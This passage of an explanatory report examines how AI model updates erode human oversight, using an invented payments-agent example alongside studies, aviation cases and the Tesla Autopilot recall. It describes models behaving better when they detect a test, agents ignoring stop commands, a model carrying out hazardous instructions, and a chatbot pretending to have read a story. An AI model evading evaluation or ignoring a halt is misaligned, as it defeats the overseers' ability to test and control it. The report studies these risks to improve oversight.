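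A system card can suggest what to test but can't replace the test, because it describes the model with the developer's prompts and tools. Fable 5's results show how much a single missing tool can change. A deployer comparing the cards for two versions should also confirm that the developer used the same scenarios for both. Otherwise, a lower failure rate may only mean that the new test was easier.

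### When the system recognises the test

A clean result is also less convincing if the system could tell it was being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models often can. Their benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*, includes transcripts of evaluations from current system cards. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate how often it fails in use.

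Recognising tests can even reverse a comparison between versions. Suppose the old payments agent recognises 20 per cent of tests and the new one 80 per cent, and both always obey when they recognise a test. The old version disobeys 4 per cent of the stop commands it takes to be real, and the new one 5 per cent. The failure rate in tests would be 3.2 per cent for the old version (0.8 × 4) and 1 per cent for the new one (0.2 × 5). The update would look like a large improvement, although the agent had become slightly less obedient in real use.

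The evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, looked for signs of suspicion in the models' written reasoning. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appeared to suspect a test, 24 per cent of its runs on hazardous tasks were unsafe, compared with 39 per cent otherwise. The other two openly available models differed in the same direction. But these are correlations, and the benchmark found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

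Test awareness is also hard to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of it in open models and found that they barely correlate, so a new version that scores low on one measure may still recognise tests in another way. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the effect on behaviour depends on which kind of test the model infers it is in, so suppressing every sign of awareness is not a reliable goal.

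Testers can at least make the tests look more like ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each recording was to come from an evaluation. Recordings based on standard benchmarks scored above 0.9 on average even before the stop request. Real developers' sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. Requests late in a session were less conspicuous than early ones. The payments company could therefore use recordings of its own batches and place most of the requests late, with some early so that it tests both cases. It can also record how the agent responds whenever the clerk stops it during normal work, since those stops aren't tests.

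None of this can prove that the agent treated a test as real, so the halt shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Biyani and colleagues' method counts a model's reply that it will stop as success without checking that any program has ended, so it doesn't test a stop outside the agent. The company can enforce some smaller corrections from outside too. For example, a gateway that blocks payments to the disputed supplier will maintain the hold even if the new version of the agent ignores the clerk's instruction.

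## What users get wrong after an update

Even if an agent obeys every stop command, the clerk still has to give the command at the right moment. She can't examine 400 payments a day, so she opens only the kinds of invoice that the old version tended to get wrong. After an update, the new version may get different kinds wrong.

### A better model and a worse result

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem where an AI system recommends an action and a person either accepts it or decides for herself. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a system that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital soon after discharge. Patients at risk get a place in an expensive support programme. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients.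 Then the developer releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients and corrects every error in the groups she checks but accepts every recommendation for elderly patients.

| Invented counts for 1,000 patients | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 50 | 20 |
| Errors in groups the doctor checks | 50 | 5 |
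| Errors on elderly patients, whom she doesn't check | 0 | 15 |
| Errors nobody catches | 0 | 15 |

The model makes 30 fewer errors, yet 15 more patients get the wrong decision. This happens because the doctor, though as careful as before, is still following a rule that had been correct for a year until the update.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where a new version is compatible if older programs still work with it. They call an update *locally compatible* with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where she trusted the system and the old version was right. In symbols, for every case *x*:

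[*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the old and new versions, *m*(*x*) means the person trusts the system on case *x*, and *A* means the recommended action is right. The update in the example fails this test because of the 15 elderly patients.

A *globally compatible* update is right wherever the old version was right, regardless of what anyone trusted. It is therefore locally compatible for every user, which helps a developer whose thousands of users all have different habits. Few updates meet such a strict standard, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score:

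*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The old version in the example was right about 950 patients, and the new one is right about 935 of them. The score is 935/950, or about 0.98.

That score is hardly better than chance. If a version with 98 per cent accuracy made its errors at random, its expected score would also be 0.98. The score also doesn't depend on where the new errors fall. If the 15 errors had been on younger patients, whom the doctor checks, she would have caught them all, but the score would have been the same.

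The score is more informative when a checker calculates it separately for the cases people accept without looking. If 300 of the 1,000 patients are elderly, the update scores 285/300, or 0.95, for them and 1.00 for everyone else. For the payments agent, the company would need a record of which invoices the clerk opens before she lets a payment through. It could then rerun old invoices on both versions and check whether the new errors are in those she usually leaves unopened.

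### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues built an online game to find out how people cope with incompatible updates, and hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play it. The workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The game assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself. The only thing workers could learn was when Marvin tended to be wrong, for example when the object was both blue and square.

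In each round, a worker could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was initially right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

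The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, in one of three ways:

- One group got an update that left the pattern of errors as it was.
- Another got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for instance.
- The last group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right.

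The compatible update improved results, but workers given the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin was never updated and remained only 80 per cent accurate. Their earnings fell while they learned the new pattern, then levelled off again.

The payoffs help explain the drop. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly earns 3.2 cents a round on average (0.8 × 4). Suppose none of the new errors fall where the old ones did and she doesn't change her habits. She still computes the answer for the old 20 per cent of objects, where Marvin is now right, and accepts all the new errors. Her average falls to 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). She would earn 1 cent if she accepted everything Marvin said, so an outdated mental model can be worse than none.

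The size of the effect at work is hard to predict. Workers in the game saw the result after every round, whereas the clerk may learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains a month later, so she would probably adapt more slowly. But the workers could not see for themselves that an answer was wrong, while an experienced clerk might spot an absurd amount on an invoice of a kind she normally trusts, if she opens it.

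### Training for compatibility

Ordinary training doesn't make updates compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay and whether a patient will die in hospital. For each task, they trained one model on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000. The successor was better every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

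The lowest compatibility score, 0.40, came from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on hospital deaths. The new model got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right, even though its area under the ROC curve, a common measure of performance, had risen from 0.68 to 0.77. That measure depends on how well a model ranks patients by risk, while compatibility counts individual recommendations, so performance can rise while compatibility falls. The 0.40 is an extreme result. Few real updates follow a 25-fold increase in training data, and a small neural network scored 0.76 on the same task.

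Developers can improve compatibility by changing what training penalises. Training normally minimises a loss, *L*, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

The dissonance *D* equals the ordinary loss on cases the old version got right, and zero on all other cases. Training therefore penalises a new error, one the old version didn't make, more than an old one. If λ is 1, the loss on a new error counts twice.

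Raising λ made the successors more compatible, with little loss of performance at first but greater losses as compatibility increased further. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

A company that buys its payments agent usually can't retrain it this way. The company can still measure compatibility on its own invoices and ask the provider whether training took compatibility into account. Bansal and colleagues see compatible updates as a complement to retraining users, which is difficult when updates are frequent.

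### Language models that lose right answers

Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of openly available models and counted the answers that went from right to wrong. The compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, so a loss of 29.3 per cent means a score of about 0.71.

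| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice in many subjects | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | HumanEval, programming | +1.2 | 15 of 125 (12.0%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
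| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH, harder mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

A small change in accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. On MMLU-Pro, the new Qwen missed 365 questions that the old one had answered correctly and gained about 430 that the old one had missed, a net improvement of 2.1 points. Someone who knew exactly which questions the old Qwen could answer, and assumed the new one could still answer them, would have been wrong about nearly a third of them.

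These figures probably overstate the problem for a good payments agent. The models were small and dated from April 2025 or earlier, and they answered the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The old Qwen got about 42 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. On school mathematics, where it got 91 per cent right, few correct answers were lost. But even a 2.6 per cent loss would affect about ten of the clerk's 400 payments a day.

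Software that could warn the clerk which payments an update is likely to have broken would help. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including the new version's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old version's. None worked best for every task and update. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence was a good guide among questions the old version had got right, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But in use nobody knows which questions those are, and across all questions the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

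The old version's low confidence predicted the lost answers fairly well on multiple choice, but little better than chance on HumanEval. An overseer who remembers where the old version had low confidence would therefore get little help with code.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old version. On one programming test, this recovered 29 per cent of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. On a mathematics test, it recovered 27 per cent but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old version failed other questions that the new one could answer. Detecting most of the warning signs also requires access to a model's internals, which providers of closed models don't give.

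### Assuming that the update helped

People can misjudge an update even when they see the old and new versions side by side. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a simple agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The agent changed after each of five rounds of corrections. Most participants then watched both versions and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

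One group watched two versions of the agent on the board where they had given their corrections. When an update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, this group chose correctly 42 per cent of the time, below chance. Another group watched the versions on a board where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 73 per cent of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking people whether they understood an update is a poor way to find out.

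Participants had some reason to expect improvement, because in a comparison group that got every update automatically, 65 per cent of the updates raised the average score. They may also have been inclined to trust changes that followed their own corrections. The clerk would be in a similar position if she had complained about badly scanned invoices and the provider announced a fix. She would naturally try the new version on a few bad scans, see that it reads them correctly and conclude that the update is good, without testing the clean invoices, where it now fails.

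Her good experience with the old version could make this worse. *The Belief Update Gate (2026)* describes how people who see an AI system succeed can carry high expectations into later tasks, even quite different ones.

### Reactions to changed assistants

The best-documented reaction to a changed language model came in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work or other practical purposes, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it.

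The practical complaints resemble the clerk's problem. Users had learned GPT-4o's quirks, written prompts that suited it and built their work around its typical output, and much of this knowledge lost its value overnight. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), some also complained that GPT-5 couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

Other users no longer knew what they were using. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes a complaint about GPT-5.1 from a user who kept choosing one model and getting another. Such a user can't reliably learn how either one behaves. Another user reported that GPT-5 had invented things twice in one session and pretended to have read a story.

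The posts are weak evidence of how common these problems are. Lai's sample consisted of English-language posts from only 381 accounts on one platform, and people who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) examined a larger collection of comments about changes of GPT model and found that 2.23 per cent explicitly expressed disappointed expectations, with phrases such as "Used to work better".

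The more serious limitation for oversight is that people complain only about changes they notice. Users will notice a colder tone from the first reply, but they won't complain if the new version gets a date wrong in a summary that nobody checks. Counting complaints after an update can therefore reveal that a model has become unpleasant without revealing its new errors.

### Surprises in the cockpit

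Aviation researchers have studied people's misunderstandings of automation for decades. They call it an *automation surprise* when the automatic system does something the crew didn't expect. One common cause is *mode confusion*. The same input can have different effects in different autopilot modes, so a pilot who is wrong about the current mode will also be wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

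Sarter and Woods's *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* reports on two studies of the flight management system, the computer that helps pilots plan and fly a route. Pilots said they were surprised when the system changed mode by itself, either because the aircraft had reached a target such as a set altitude or because a protective function had activated. Their training had taught them to operate the system in standard situations, where such surprises are least likely.

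An update can add modes to an AI system. Suppose the new payments agent switches to batch processing whenever more than 200 invoices are waiting. In normal operation, the clerk's "reject" button cancels a payment. In batch mode, it only moves the payment to the next batch. If the screen doesn't show the mode clearly, she may believe she has stopped a payment that goes out an hour later. Testing the button when few invoices are waiting wouldn't reveal this.

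### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic function that nobody had told pilots about, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the one sensor it relied on showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, and it could do this repeatedly. False sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

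The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how removing references to MCAS affected the training of pilots who moved to the MAX from earlier 737s, and how Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS. According to the magazine *Flying*, Boeing left out MCAS-specific training because it assumed pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar emergency in which the tail moves when it shouldn't. If that assumption had been right, pilots could have stopped MCAS without knowing it existed.

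The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumption in a September 2019 report, without judging the pilots' actions. It found that the crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessments. Boeing had based those assumptions on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, which the NTSB said did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. The faulty readings had also set off other warnings, and together they did not lead the crews to the correct procedure immediately. According to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all these warnings together.

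The crews failed at different steps. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the Lion Air pilots never used the procedure for stopping the system, although another crew had used it on an earlier flight of the same aircraft. A test that happened to involve the earlier crew would have suggested that the assumption was sound. The Ethiopian pilots did switch the system off, but by then this wasn't enough to make the aircraft safe. It was flying so fast that they couldn't adjust the tail by hand, and they switched the system on again.

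Boeing then redesigned MCAS. Shepardson (2019) reported that it would compare readings from two sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The NTSB wanted safety assessments to consider how every possible alarm would affect pilots' responses. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it also required new pilot training.

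### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Boeing made an untested assumption about pilots. A company using an AI system makes the same kind of assumption when it writes in its risk assessment that the clerk will notice wrong payments, without watching her try to find the new version's errors.

MCAS differs from a retrained language model in that engineers had written its rules and could have explained them to pilots in a few sentences. They could also reproduce its faults in a simulator and limit it with a fixed rule about sensor readings. When a provider retrains a language model, nobody has a full list of its new errors. The provider can disclose that the model has changed, and often how its average scores changed. But it can't warn the clerk about clean invoices if it doesn't know that the new version misreads them.

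The clerk also gets less warning than the pilots did. They knew within moments that something was badly wrong, though they struggled to work out what it was. A wrong payment looks like any other line on the clerk's screen and sets off no alarm, so she may never investigate. Measures meant to reduce confusion in the cockpit, such as fewer and clearer warnings, would help her only after something had detected the error.

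Pilots also train on a particular type of aircraft, and regulators normally have to approve changes to its design. By contrast, the provider of the payments agent may change its model several times a year, sometimes without notice, so the clerk may still be learning one version's weaknesses when the next arrives.

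## Informing, retraining and testing the people who oversee the system

The clerk's company can tell her what has changed in a new version, let her practise on it, and then measure whether she catches its errors. That way, she doesn't have to learn its weaknesses from suppliers' complaints.

### What to put in a change notice

Providers usually announce an update in release notes written for buyers and engineers. These list new features, bug fixes and average scores. An overseer needs a change notice that explains what the system now does differently, where it makes new errors, what to check, and how the procedure for stopping it has changed. For the payments agent, the two documents might compare like this.

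| What the clerk needs to know | Release notes | Change notice |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does differently | "Smart delegation and supplier management" | It hands some batches to another company's agent and can change suppliers' bank details. |
| Where the new errors fall | "Accuracy up from 95 to 98 per cent" | It made 20 errors on 1,000 old invoices. Of these, 15 were on clean invoices with a credit note, which the old version got right. |
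| What to check | Nothing | Open every invoice with a credit note, however clean the scan. You can open fewer bad scans. |
| How stopping has changed | Nothing | When more than 200 invoices are waiting, "reject" only postpones a payment. The stop button doesn't reach the other company's agent, so phone its duty desk as well. |

The release notes may be accurate, but their only figure would encourage the clerk to check less just when her old habits have stopped working. She has no time to open 400 invoices a day, so each new check has to replace an old one, and the change notice also lists something she can stop checking.

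Finding the new errors takes the most work, because the company has to rerun old invoices and sort the errors by kind. Even then the list will be incomplete. By the rule of three, a kind of error that never appears in 1,000 invoices may still affect up to about 3 in 1,000, or more than one payment a day. The notice should therefore state how many invoices the company tested, so that the clerk doesn't assume it lists every kind of error.

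### Matching the training to the change

Overseers need only read a notice about some changes, but they need much more preparation for others. Aviation has a scale for this. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, a board of FAA staff can work out what pilots who already fly the older model need to learn. The current guidance, FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), uses levels A to E for both the training and the check that follows it. The last column below applies the scale to the payments agent.

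| Level | Training for pilots | Check afterwards | Comparable change to the payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | None at the time | The due date moves to another column |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | A check on the task or system | The agent flags payments by a new rule |
| C | Practice on a device that simulates particular systems | A check on such a device | "Reject" works differently in batch mode |
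| D | Practice of whole tasks in real time, on a device that simulates flight | A check in a real-time scenario | The agent makes new kinds of error at a higher speed and explains them fluently |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator | A full proficiency check | The agent takes on a new job, such as granting customers credit |

Level A is only for differences that pilots will notice and handle easily, or that barely change their procedures and do no harm if they forget or never read the bulletin. The same condition works for change notices, so a clerk needs more than a notice if forgetting it could let a wrong payment go out.

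The board grades a difference by what it requires of the pilot, which may have little to do with how much engineering it took. In the FAA's examples, an updated engine may need only a bulletin, but a new kind of speedbrake requires level D training and checking. Similarly, a one-line prompt edit that makes the agent's explanations more persuasive could require more practice for overseers than a new model that makes the same mistakes as the old one.

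The board also tests the training. Pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course, and the board then checks whether they can handle the differences. If they fail, the aircraft may require a higher level of training, but the result doesn't count against the pilots' licences. Since the 737 MAX crashes, these evaluations have had to include airline pilots of varying experience from American and foreign carriers, according to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. The payments company could likewise try its course on the deputy who covers for the clerk twice a year, because he may need more training than she does.

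The FAA's scale is harder to apply to AI because it starts from a list of differences, and that list is never complete for a retrained model. So the company has to test the clerk on the new version's real errors as well as on the items in the notice.

### Prediction tests

A prediction test shows whether the clerk's mental model matches the new version. She looks at invoices she hasn't seen before, without the agent's output, and predicts whether the agent will handle each one correctly. The company compares her predictions with what the agent does. Solomon and colleagues' experiment suggests that asking her whether she understands the update would be less reliable.

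If the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts success will score about 98 per cent on a random sample of invoices without knowing anything about the agent's weaknesses. A better test has equal numbers of invoices that the agent gets right and wrong, and scores the two groups separately. The results might look like this, with different invoices each time.

| Version tested | Errors she predicted | Correct payments she expected to be wrong |
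|---|---|---|
| Old version | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| New version, before the notice | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| New version, after the notice | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Before the clerk reads the notice, she still expects the new version to misread bad scans, which it reads well, and she trusts its readings of the clean invoices it gets wrong. Reading the notice corrects most of these misjudgments. If her score had stayed at 5 after she read it, the company would have to rewrite the notice or give her some practice.

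### Seeded-error tests

Someone who can predict the agent's errors in quiet conditions may still miss them when busy. To test the clerk at work, the company can mix known errors into her real payments and measure the share she stops. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call such errors canaries in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They suggest that an overseer who misses them may need a break, different work or retraining.

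The most realistic errors to plant are those each version made when the company reran its old invoices, shown with the explanations that version gave. The payment gateway keeps a hidden list of the planted errors and blocks any that the clerk lets through, so no money leaves the company. Planting two each working day for four weeks gives 40 errors without making the clerk's work look unusual.

Suppose she catches 34 of 40 errors with the old version and 22 of 40 with the new one. Her catch rate has fallen from 85 to 55 per cent, or by 30 points. The standard error of that difference is

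√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.097

or 9.7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 49 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the real fall could be fairly small or very large.

With only 40 errors per version, the test is much better at detecting large falls than small ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 75 per cent, the company would need about 250 errors per version. At two a day, that would take about six months of working days for each version, and the provider may release another update before then.

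The number of wrong payments that go out depends on how many errors the agent makes as well as the share the clerk catches. The clerk used to miss 15 per cent of errors and now misses 45 per cent. If the old version made 30 errors in 1,000 payments, an average of 4.5 got past her (30 × 0.15). If the new version makes 10, the average is still 4.5 (10 × 0.45). If it makes 15, the average rises to 6.75, so more wrong payments go out even though the update halved the agent's errors.

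The company should also count the correct payments she stops. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to intervene. A fall in the catch rate can then mean that the clerk finds it harder to tell wrong payments from right ones, or that she wants more evidence before she acts. Psychologists measure the ability to tell them apart with

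d′ = z(share of errors stopped) − z(share of correct payments stopped)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose she stopped 5 per cent of correct payments before the update, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. If she still stops 5 per cent afterwards, d′ falls to about 1.8, and she needs practice in recognising the new errors. But if she now stops only 0.5 per cent, d′ is still about 2.7. She can tell the payments apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to reject them, perhaps because her manager complained about delays. More practice wouldn't solve that problem.

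Tests like these also have a drawback for the clerk. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data in performance reviews. They also mention Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If the clerk's bonus depended on her catch rate, she could reach 100 per cent by rejecting every payment. The company should tell her that it plants errors, though not when, and use the results to judge the update and the training, as the FAA does with its test pilots.

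### What erodes oversight as systems improve

The clerk's catch rate may also fall between updates. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They ran no experiment, but reviewed research on automation, psychology and human-computer interaction, applied it to agents and listed remedies.

People agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, which contributes to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system. The clerk sees the agent's decision first all day, because every payment on her screen is one the agent has proposed.

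Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. A more accurate agent may make this worse, because checking would rarely turn up an error. If errors fell from 30 to 3 in every 1,000 payments, the clerk would encounter one in about every 333 payments instead of one in about every 33.

Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and are least prepared for the moments when they have to step in. A clerk who no longer matches invoices with orders herself may lose her sense of which amounts are plausible.

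The evidence varies in how closely it fits the clerk's job. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is close to approving payments based on the agent's summary. They also cite initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is much further from checking payments. Some of their evidence on boredom comes from a blog and a Reddit post. The company can't use any of this to work out how much its own clerk's catch rate has fallen, so it still needs the seeded errors.

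Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while its plan is still running. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second reply applies well to the payments office, where the clerk may get a new version every month.

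Poor oversight could affect the next version of the system. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system works. If tired overseers approve whatever reads well, training on their approvals could favour agents that write confident summaries and present oversimplified plans. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it in agents. But OpenAI's experience with a GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up ratings as a reward makes it plausible.

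Several of their remedies would suit the payments office. The clerk could write down her own view of a doubtful invoice before seeing the agent's. She could process some invoices by hand each week, which would also prepare her to pay suppliers during a suspension. A colleague could take over the screen for part of the day. The company could record how long she takes to review each payment, since faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate may mean she has stopped looking closely.

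### Whether explanations help

Better explanations, a popular remedy, can raise trust without improving oversight. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but warn that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that explanations can be wrong or lead people to settle on a judgement too early. Studies they cite found that users take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Gaube and colleagues likewise conclude that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that overseers will understand a system or intervene reliably.

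Some explanations can still help. According to Gaube and colleagues, tools that clarify why a warning sign matters can help overseers interpret what they see. An explanation is probably most useful when the overseer can check it against something else. If the agent writes "matches order 4417", the clerk can open the order, but "consistent with this supplier's usual pattern" gives her little to check.

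The company can test whether the agent's explanations affect how many errors the clerk catches by showing half of the planted errors with an explanation and half without. Suppose the 22 errors she caught after the update were 13 of the 20 without an explanation and 9 of the 20 with one. The explanations seem to have lowered her detection rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of about 10 points to a loss of about 50, so they may have made no difference. The company would need over 90 errors with explanations and over 90 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point effect. Asking the clerk which screen she prefers is quicker but could mislead, because initial evidence suggests that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

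### The Tesla Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to improve drivers' oversight of its Autopilot system through a software update. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The investigation covered roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

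In its recall filing, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. But Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that the company didn't agree with the regulator's findings. Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update. According to the news site Teslarati, it added checks on the use of Autosteer, the steering function, including when drivers used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autosteer.

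NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the remedy the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. The agency had identified 20 crashes after the remedy, and its first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the agency's finding that, with the camera obscured, it could detect no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update.

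The test of the warnings is stronger evidence than the crashes. Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show whether the remedy worked unless the crash rate is compared with the rate before the remedy, adjusted for how far people drove with Autopilot on. The warnings can be compared directly between the two versions, though only under one test condition, and an earlier warning would not prove that drivers looked up sooner. To measure that, NHTSA would need to compare how quickly drivers took over with each version.

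By late January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99 per cent, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure shows how many cars got the software, but not whether drivers paid more attention. A payments company would have the same problem if it recorded only that 99 per cent of its overseers had opened the change notice. Drivers could also take over at any time before and after the update, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

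The inquiry's status in 2026 is uncertain because NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. The agency is also investigating Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system, in a separate case. In March 2026 it moved that case to a later stage and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine how well an updated version of the system detects poor visibility and how it warns the driver. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some of the agency's questions.

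## How much understanding meaningful human control requires

A driver with a working takeover button, or a clerk with a working stop button, may still be wrong about what the system will do next. The question of how much such a person must understand to be in control of the system first became prominent in the arms control debate about meaningful human control.

### From a campaign phrase to a theory

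According to Wood (2026), Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he urged the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit his organisation, the British non-profit Article 36, with putting human control at the centre of the discussion.

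The group's early papers said little about what the phrase required. A fuller account in Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) names four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

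The group doesn't say how much of each is enough. It also accepts that nobody has absolute control over a weapon, since soldiers never know exactly what will happen when they use one.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the phrase "meaningful human control" into a theory. They started from an account of moral responsibility in which a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. From this they derived two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

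Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter for them, across a wide range of situations, including ones that haven't come up yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but relied on snow in the background to do it. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A payments agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the clerk wants it to hold every payment to a changed bank account, and it does, but only because the suppliers concerned all sent scanned letters. If a supplier then announced a new account in a clean PDF, the agent wouldn't hold the payment.

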